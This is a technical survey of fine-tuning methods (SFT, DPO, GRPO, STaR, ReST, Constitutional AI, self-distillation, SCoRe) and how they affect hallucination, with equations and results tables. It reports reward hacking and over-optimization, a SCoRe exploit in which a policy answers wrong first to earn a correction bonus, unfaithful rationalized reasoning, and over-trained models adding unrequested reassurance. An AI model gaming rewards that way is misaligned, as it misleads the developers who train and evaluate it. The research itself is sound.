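(1/n) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ_it is the probability of its t-th token under the updated policy divided by its probability under π_old. The clip function limits that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in the 90% answer by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering the probability of a token in the 40% answer by more than 20%. This keeps one group of answers from changing the policy too much. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, uses the same clipping but estimates its baseline with a second network, typically as large as the policy.

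| Claims supported | SFT on the best answer | DPO on the widest pair | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Copied | Preferred | +1.21 |
| 80% | Unused | Unused | +0.73 |
| 50% | Unused | Unused | −0.73 |
| 40% | Unused | Rejected | −1.21 |

GRPO uses all four answers, but it applies one advantage to every token in an answer. The false claim in the 90% answer therefore gets the same +1.21 as the true ones, while the four true claims in the 40% answer get −1.21. Sampling many groups helps because claims that appear mostly in low-scoring answers lose probability overall.

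If all four answers had scored 0.5, every advantage would be 0. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Only the KL penalty would still change the parameters, and it contains no information about which answers were better. Eight rollouts therefore give no reward signal if they all name Murakami or all name Fosse. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TruthRL* that the same happens when a group contains only false answers and "I don't know" and the reward scores both alike.

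The choice of reward affects how often this happens. Each of the four biographies contains at least one error, so Chen and colleagues' binary reward would give them all 0 if the verifier caught the errors. If each rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, all n rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight rollouts, that probability is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 66% at p = 0.95 and 85% at p = 0.02. Training on very easy or very hard prompts therefore wastes most of the sampling.

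### The origins of filtered self-training

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned SFT on accepted answers into a loop, drawing on an earlier reinforcement learning method called expert iteration. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, along with questions whose answers were known and a handful of worked examples to put in the prompt. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
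2. A program keeps the chains that end in the known answer.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, the prompt adds the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new chain. Chains that now reach the answer join the training set, without the hint.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on all the accepted chains, and the resulting model starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples. STaR raised this to 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning scored 60.0%, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with the same training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%.

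The program in step 2 does not check the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right about 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the correct answer on 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60. About 12 of the guesses pass, so about 12 of the 52 accepted chains, or 23%, would train the model on bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose reasoning only stated that the chosen option had the required property. Sampling with more randomness produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic problems the written working eventually became meaningless.

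The hints may also teach the model to rationalize, which is one form of unfaithful reasoning. The model writes a hinted chain to justify an answer it has been given, and training then presents the chain as the way to reach that answer. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) left the hints out because, in early experiments, they substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

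By one measure, the reasoning also improved. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank chains for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The participants were 30% more likely to rank the STaR chain above the earlier one. This small test measured how convincing the chains were, not whether they reflected how the model reached its answers.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied a similar loop to translation, where many outputs can be correct. In a *Grow* step, the policy generates many translations of each sentence. A trained reward model scores the translations, and several *Improve* steps fine-tune the policy on those that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so ReST reduces the total by using each batch several times.

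On a German–English data set, the average reward rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps. A second Grow step and three Improve steps brought it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much training data as one Grow step provided. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the supervised model, but their ranking of the variants differed from the reward model's. They rated one Grow step best, so the later gains in reward were probably over-optimization.

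Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on problems whose answers a program can check. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and kept up to ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Test accuracy rose by about six percentage points. On programming, with 2,342 training problems, the first round of sampling and training brought most of the gain, and the second made test results worse, probably through overfitting.

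These loops are closely related to reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected reward, which gives the direction to change the parameters, is E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]. When r is 0 or 1, rejected answers contribute nothing, which leaves the SFT gradient on the accepted answers. Filtered SFT, however, takes many steps on the same stored answers and never directly lowers the probability of a rejected one.

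### Why true answers can teach hallucination

STaR and ReST train mainly on the model's own text. SFT often uses answers written by people or by other models, and training on these answers can increase hallucination even when they are entirely true.

Gekhman et al. (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with short factual questions, such as where a place is located. Before fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, they asked it each question using ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as Unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions outside the training set.

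The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. They did best on held-out questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when they had learned few of the Unknown facts and these examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the models had learned everything in the training set and performed worse. For a model trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

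Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship in an equation:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

The regression explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy. It predicts an accuracy of 44.2% for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and 36.4% if half the facts are Unknown. On types of question absent from training, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Stopping training early prevented most of the loss in accuracy, as did removing the Unknown examples. Models trained on facts that the original model got right only some of the time did better overall than models trained on only the best-known facts (43.6% against 40.5%).

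Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model responds when it does not know the answer. They hypothesize that training can still lower the loss on unfamiliar questions by teaching the model a "blind guess", the distribution of responses that best fits all the unfamiliar examples together. The model then falls back on that guess when asked a new unfamiliar question.

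To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the same split. On trivia, they changed the target for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions while still answering most familiar ones. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets regardless of familiarity, how often the model declined to answer did not track how familiar the questions were. Models trained with PPO showed the same fallback behaviour.

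This would explain why ordinary SFT makes models guess. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct short answers and tested it on four question sets without giving it documents. The average hallucination rate rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. The two rates after training add up to 100%, so the model had stopped declining to answer.

Gekhman and colleagues' models lost facts they had known, which a blind guess does not explain. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats that loss as forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

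They then taught models invented facts. The models forgot more real facts as the number of invented ones grew if the invented names resembled real ones, but forgot almost nothing if the names were random strings of characters, even after a million new facts. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar facts already stored. If the cause were limited storage or a general habit of answering, both kinds of name should have caused forgetting.

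Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy on the other known facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. The second remedy was *self-distillation*, in which the developer trains the model briefly on known facts, freezes a copy of it, and then continues training with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. Accuracy on the other known facts then fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as under ordinary SFT. On general instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally, the self-distilled model also ended with higher factual accuracy than the ordinary SFT model (85.2% against 79.5%) and followed instructions slightly better.

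The other approach is to change the training answers. *PRISM* (2026) mentions methods that keep only examples the model is familiar with, or that replace the single correct token with a softer spread of probabilities. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of rewriting the answers claim by claim. In one of them, Recall Rewrite, a second model writes five questions about each claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. The claim stays if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to at most two contradict it. The second model then removes the other claims from the answer, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

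They trained Qwen3 4B on 3,468 conversations and had each version write biographies of 500 people:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The model's own, keeping only verified claims | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original, keeping only recalled claims | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

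Training on the model's own unchecked answers did not help, but rewriting them to keep only verified claims did. In the example, this method would have removed the false tenth of the best biography before SFT trained the model to copy it. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused about half the requests. The biographies it did write contained a little over ten supported claims each, about as many as those from the model trained on the original answers. But they were probably about better-known people, which would bias the comparison in its favor. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model had hallucinated.

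### Stored answers and fresh rollouts

In *offline* training, the developer collects and scores the answers once, then trains on that fixed set. SFT and DPO usually work this way. In *on-policy* training, such as GRPO, the current policy generates the answers, so the developer needs new rollouts and verdicts throughout training. STaR and ReST fall between the two because they refresh their data once per round.

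Offline training needs fewer verdicts. Scoring eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes 80,000 verdicts, which the developer can reuse for several training runs. A GRPO run of 500 updates with 512 rollouts each needs 256,000 verdicts, and each update has to wait until its rollouts are scored. A slow claim-by-claim checker may therefore be practical for building DPO pairs but not for GRPO. Stored answers are also easier to inspect before training starts.

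A fixed data set also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the critic, because the policy cannot generate new answers during training that the critic overrates. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained with PPO, the policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, a possible sign of reward hacking. The BLEU score did not change with ReST. Offline training is still affected by the critic's mistakes on the stored answers, and repeated Grow steps make over-optimization more likely.

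Stored answers show only the starting model's errors. Once DPO has made the 40% biography rare, training on that pair does little to correct the errors the policy makes now. Singh and colleagues measured how much refreshing the data helps. Three ordinary rounds gave 41.9% accuracy on competition mathematics, only 1.6 points more than the 40.3% from a single round with three times as many sampled solutions.

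The source of the answers may also matter. Singh and colleagues trained one model on human-written solutions to about 5,000 problems and another on its own correct solutions to the same problems, with one solution per problem. The model-written solutions worked better. But a model's own solutions cover only problems it can already solve some of the time. PaLM 2-S, a smaller model, learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

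Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the training data does not cover. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models. They found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and matched or exceeded SFT on the new task. They attribute the difference to on-policy data, not to the KL penalty or the way the algorithm estimates advantages. Data that was only approximately on-policy also reduced forgetting, which would lower the compute needed to get this benefit.

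*RL's Razor* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by separating two features of reinforcement learning, fresh samples and learning from bad answers. It compared four methods on science questions. GRPO has both features, and a simpler algorithm uses fresh samples but learns only from the correct ones. SFT has neither, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, learns from bad answers in stored data. The two methods that used fresh samples reached the same performance on the new task with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and that divergence predicted how much a model forgot.

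This also fits the success of self-distillation. Sampling from the policy and adding a KL penalty to SFT both limit how far the model's output distribution moves. If the movement itself causes forgetting, either should help.

A simplified calculation shows why on-policy training moves the model less. Suppose each possible answer is a single option and p is the current probability of the correct one. An SFT step raises that option's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, while a basic reinforcement learning step raises it, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p). If the policy names Fosse 25% of the time, these values are 0.75 for SFT and 0.19 for reinforcement learning. If it names him 0.1% of the time, they are 0.999 and 0.001. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the answers the model is least likely to give, including the Unknown facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, while reinforcement learning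 hardly changes them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows the difference but does not remove it.

SFT can get some of this protection too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models on a series of tasks and mixes in the model's own answers to earlier ones. The paper measures forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones. A Qwen model's backward transfer was −13.93 points with plain SFT, −2.29 with a 1% replay budget, and −0.65 with a 10% budget. Replaying low-scoring answers was worse than replaying the original training data, so the method still needs a critic to choose good answers.

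Even with on-policy training, the policy can learn to satisfy a poor reward at the expense of other skills. In the hallucination experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward lowered a measure of general response quality by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for their binary reward. The researchers also stopped training if scores on any test of general skills fell by more than 10%.

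### When to use each method

SFT suits behaviour that the policy rarely or never produces, because GRPO can reinforce only responses that appear among the rollouts. The training answers should stay mostly within what the model knows. If they don't, the developer should add a penalty such as self-distillation and stop early. SFT also works with a slow critic. A rewriting step can remove false claims that a whole-answer score would let through.

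DPO makes sense when the critic ranks answers more reliably than it scores them, or when running the critic throughout training would take too much compute. DPO needs pairs of answers that differ in accuracy but are similar in length and style. If the policy has changed a lot since the developer collected the pairs, training on new pairs from the current policy is likely to be more useful than further training on the old ones.

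Reinforcement learning is the better choice when the critic is fast and hard to exploit, the policy already produces some good answers, and the developer wants the policy to keep its other skills. Training should use prompts whose rollouts earn different rewards. A developer can also start with SFT to make the desired responses common enough to sample, then switch to GRPO.

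## Training on written criticism

SFT, DPO and GRPO all reduce the critic's judgement to a selection, a ranking or a number. That shows that an answer failed, but not where it failed or how to fix it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, print a typical failure. A model has to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then gives the remainder as 1. An answer checker and a critic that writes comments (the comment here is invented) would return:

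- *Score:* 0.
- *Written criticism:* "The reduction to 192 is correct. The last step is wrong, because 7 × 27 = 189 and 192 therefore leaves 3."

If GRPO used only the score, it would penalize the correct reduction along with the mistake. The written criticism identifies the mistaken step and gives the correct result. Criticism would also help in the Nobel example if all eight rollouts named Murakami, because a critic with a search engine could write that Jon Fosse won.

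However, each update to the model requires a target text or a number, so a training method has to convert the written criticism into one of these.

### Critique, revise, fine-tune

*Constitutional AI* gets a target text by having the model act on the criticism. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company Anthropic started from a model trained only to be helpful and wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. The first stage works as follows:

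1. The model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on one of the principles asks the model what is harmful about its answer. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite, and the model now advises against the idea. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, each time with a randomly drawn principle.
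4. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers. The criticisms themselves are not part of these training examples.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 such prompts and got about 730,000 revisions. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

They also tried skipping step 2 and asking for a revision directly. Without the criticism, small models' revisions were less harmless, but there was little difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers, probably mostly because of the instruction to remove harmful content. That result may not carry over to factual errors, because a mistaken criticism about a fact can lead the model to replace a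 true claim with a false one, whereas an overstated criticism about harm makes the answer too cautious.

The second stage uses scores again. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model receives both, labelled A and B, along with a principle for choosing between them. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, those numbers become the training target for a preference model. These graded targets worked much better than labels of 1 and 0. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

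Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than both the first-stage models and models trained on human feedback. With too much training, though, the models added stock reassurance, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to harmful prompts. Other trained reward models are also subject to this kind of over-optimization.

### Teaching the model that did not see the criticism

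The first stage of *Constitutional AI* trains on every revision, whether or not it improved the answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add a reward that checks the revisions. Their aim is a better first answer, since users rarely supply a criticism and wait for a second attempt. For each prompt x₀:

1. The policy writes an answer y₀, and a checker scores it.
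2. A critic writes a criticism c₀.
3. The policy receives x₀, y₀ and c₀ together as a new prompt x₁ and writes a revised answer y₁, which the checker also scores.
4. The update changes the probability of y₁ given x₀ alone, as if the model had written the revision without any help.

This is *self-distillation*. The model that saw the criticism teaches the model that did not, and both have the same parameters. (In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the teacher was an earlier frozen copy that saw nothing extra.) With N answers per prompt, the update direction is

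(1/N) Σ_i [ R(x₀, y₁ⁱ) − b ] ∇ log π(y₁ⁱ | x₀), where b = (1/N) Σ_j R(x₀, y₀ʲ)

The baseline b is the average score of the *first* answers. If two of eight first answers and all eight revisions are correct, b is 0.25 and each revision gets an advantage of +0.75. An incorrect revision would get −0.25, making the policy less likely to repeat it. GRPO's usual baseline, the average score of the revisions, would give all eight correct revisions an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them even though the criticism had worked perfectly.

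The exact update would also weight each revision by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), because the policy sampled y₁ after seeing the criticism. If removing the criticism makes each token 2% less probable, the weight for a 300-token answer is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. The weights vary widely between answers and made training unstable, so Song and colleagues leave them out and accept some bias.

Their second method, *feedback modeling*, trains the policy to predict the critic's comment. It adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts:

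L = −E[ Σ_h log π(c_h | x_h, y_h) ]

Here h is the attempt number. Every criticized answer contributes to this loss, including the failed ones, but the loss doesn't train the model on corrected answers. Song and colleagues argue that predicting criticism improves internal representations that rare rewards would barely affect. A model trained this way can also criticize its own answers after deployment, which raised accuracy for a few rounds before the gains levelled off.

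They trained Llama 3.1 8B, using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the critic. The table gives the percentage accuracy of first answers, with no criticism in the prompt. The last row instead gives a judge model's score out of 10.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with criticism and a second attempt | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
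| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (story writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods helped most on the puzzles, where the training and test problems were very similar, and less in mathematics. On AIME 2024, self-distillation scored 8.8% and GRPO 5.8%, a difference of less than one of the 30 problems. Adding the criticism and a second attempt to GRPO did little to improve first answers, except on Binary Matrix.

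Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a sentence that only told the model whether its answer was correct. But the critic was about 30 times larger than the Llama model it criticized, so some of the criticism's benefit may have come from the critic's greater knowledge. Training Llama on the critic's own solutions would have helped separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include this baseline.

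### Re-scoring the original answer

Sampling a revision roughly doubles the text that the policy has to generate. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this with a method called SDPO. The model that sees the feedback f does not write a new answer. It only computes how probable each token of the original answer would have been, had f been in the prompt. The loss is

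L_SDPO(θ) = Σ_t D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and the update treats the second distribution as fixed. Each possible token ŷ at each position then has its own advantage:

A_t(ŷ) = log [ π_θ(ŷ | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(ŷ | x, y_<t) ]

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the plus sign from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises that of a closing bracket from 0.05 to 0.85. The plus sign then gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, and the bracket gets +2.8. Tokens whose probability does not change get 0.

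However, the original function was right on the usual reading of the request. SDPO would still train the model to change it, because the loss has no separate check on whether the feedback is justified.

In the main experiments, the feedback came from running the code (error messages and failed tests) and from any correct solution among the other rollouts. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SFT on successful answers from the model that saw the feedback reached 42.7%. After 60 steps, SDPO scored 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO beat GRPO only slightly on small models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

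Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, pointed out that these models had trained and been tested on the same 131 problems. Only half of each problem's test cases were new at evaluation. They reproduced SDPO's early lead over GRPO on the training problems, then divided the problems into separate training and test sets. Over 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems changed as follows:

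| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

They also trained Qwen3-8B on one science at a time. On average, SDPO and GRPO improved the model by similar amounts in that science. In other domains, SDPO lowered its average accuracy by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Hübotter and colleagues found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on code and used different tests.

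The replication does not cover the methods of Song and colleagues, which keep an explicit reward. SDPO's feedback also often included a full solution, which differs from criticism and has its own risks. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) studied a related method in which the teacher sees a reference solution. The trained models began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in their prompts, and did so increasingly often over 100 steps. Validation accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Appealing to a nonexistent document is a hallucination, so this training introduced the kind of fault developers are trying to remove.

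*DemoPSD* (2026) explains the leak with the inequality I(y_t; y* | x, y_<t) > 0, where I is mutual information. The inequality means that the teacher's next token y_t depends on the solution y* even when the question x and the earlier tokens y_<t are known. Since the student never sees y*, it cannot match the teacher exactly. It can get closer by memorizing the solution to each question, but this does not help with new questions.

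A teacher that has seen the answer is also likely to express less uncertainty. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of training suppressed words such as "wait" and "perhaps" and made models worse at correcting themselves while reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work in which giving the teacher a full solution harmed reasoning models more than giving it only the final answer. If the same happened with factual questions, a model might make false statements more confidently.

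Criticism looks like the safer input. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) rates criticism matched to the model's errors as helpful and full solutions as useless or harmful. It also rates feedback from running code as helpful, but that rating is based on the SDPO results and was published before the replication.

### Training a model to revise its own answers

A model could also look for its own mistakes after deployment, without a critic. Kumar and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, receives a fixed instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. A checker scores both attempts during training, but at test time the model has to detect any errors without the checker.

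Without correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, solved 52.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after a second look at its answers. Kumar and colleagues then tried SFT on two datasets, one of the model's own successful corrections and one that paired its wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right.

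| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
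| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning fell short for two reasons. The training data contained the original model's mistakes, so as training went on, the model got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own new ones. The model could also fit the data by writing the best first answer it could and then barely changing it, which Kumar and colleagues call *behavior collapse*. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts fixed the first problem but still led to behavior collapse.

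SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. Stage I maximizes

E[ r(y₂) − β₂ D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

Only the second attempt y₂ earns a reward, and the KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The policy can therefore raise its reward mainly by revising better. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

E[ r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) ]

It also keeps a light KL penalty. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reran the method with α = 10, which gives the two attempts a total reward of 11 for going from wrong to right, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice and −9 for going from right to wrong.

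With these numbers, the policy can earn more reward by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. Abbasloo and Cheng observed this exploit while developing a different method that also rewards corrections. It does not seem to have happened in Kumar and colleagues' mathematics run, since first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on mathematics by 15.6 points. The original model's accuracy fell 11.2 points on the second attempt, while the trained model's rose 4.4. Of the 500 problems, the trained model corrected 6 more than the original and changed 72 fewer from right to wrong, so it mainly learned to leave right answers alone. It learned more about correcting errors in code. On the programming test HumanEval, the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. In mathematics, leaving out either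 Stage I or the bonus roughly halved the gain between attempts.

Later methods separated checking from correcting. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) mentions S²R, which trains the two skills in separate stages, and ReVISE, which trains the model to verify its own work. The ReVISE paper reports that repeated refinement can become unstable.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether SCoRe helps a model judge criticism that may be wrong. SCoRe training raised the average accuracy of first answers from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. They then gave each version of Qwen the starting model's answers and counterarguments written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the answer was right and the counterargument wrong, the SCoRe version kept the answer 26.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the starting model. SCoRe does not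 train models on counterarguments, so this result shows a limit of the method more than a failure to do what it was designed for.

Their own method, Self-Disagreement, does train on them. The policy answers, argues against its answer even if it is right, rules on whether the objection's answer is correct, and then answers again. The reward is

R = β c_S + 0.4 c_v + c_T − 0.5 cap − 0.5 stub

The terms c_T, c_v and c_S are 1 if the first answer, the ruling and the final answer are correct, respectively. *Cap* is 1 if the policy gave up a right answer, and *stub* is 1 if it rejected a valid objection to a wrong answer and stayed wrong. β is 2 when both the first answer and the objection are wrong, and 1 otherwise. (A separate penalty covers badly formatted output.)

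In the same test, the Self-Disagreement version of Qwen kept 78.0% of the right answers, but it accepted 73.4% of the valid corrections, compared with 97.0% for the starting model. The average of the two rates still rose from 63.8% to 75.7%.

### From reasoning errors to false claims

None of these works reports a hallucination rate among its main results, or tests whether a chain of thought reflects what led to the answer. They measured other things:

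| Work | What it measured in the trained models |
|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mathematics and code |
| Song and colleagues | Puzzles, mathematics and creative writing |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Code, science questions and tool use, with tests of instruction following and general knowledge to detect forgetting |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | Code, science questions, tool use and mathematics |
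| Abbasloo and Cheng | Accuracy before and after a challenge, on mathematics, code, science and general knowledge |

The science and general-knowledge tests come closest to measuring hallucination, because a wrong answer may be a false statement about the world. But they score only accuracy, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer.

Another advantage of mathematics and code is that a checker can reject a wrong revision caused by mistaken criticism, as in the self-distillation method of Song and colleagues. For a long factual answer such as a biography, the developer would probably have to score the revision with the same kind of verifier that informed the criticism. If the verifier wrongly rejects a true claim, the model is told to remove the claim and then rewarded for removing it.

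Whether a factual criticism supplies the correct answer may also matter. If it gives the name Jon Fosse, the revision will probably contain that name, and self-distillation will make the model more likely to give it when the criticism is absent. This could help a model that already knows the fact but rarely recalls it. If the model does not know the fact, the update resembles SFT on an Unknown fact, which Gekhman and colleagues linked to more errors on other questions. A criticism that only reports finding no support for Murakami's prize would let the model drop the claim or decline to answer, without learning a new fact. Training copies of the same model on each kind of criticism and comparing their hallucination rates on questions outside the training set would show whether the difference matters.

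## Short answers: rewarding correct answers, errors and "I don't know"

The critic in the Nobel example gave "I don't know" the same score as a false name. When a question has one short answer, the developer can change this by setting separate rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining. In theory, these rewards determine how sure the model should be before it answers, but in practice the model's behavior also depends on how the training algorithm turns the rewards into updates.

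### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Let q be the probability that the model's answer to a question is right. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering earns q on average and declining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than declining, even when q is 1%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument about both training and benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). As Che, Yuan and colleagues summarize it in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Kalai and Nachum's group proposed penalizing errors, giving zero or partial credit for abstaining, and telling the model what the penalty is.

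GRPO turns the incentive to guess into weight updates. Of the eight rollouts in the Nobel example, two named Fosse, five named Murakami and one read "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the Fosse answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training therefore discourages the "I don't know" response as strongly as each Murakami answer. Under this reward, "I don't know" can never get a positive advantage, and it becomes less likely whenever another rollout in the group is correct.

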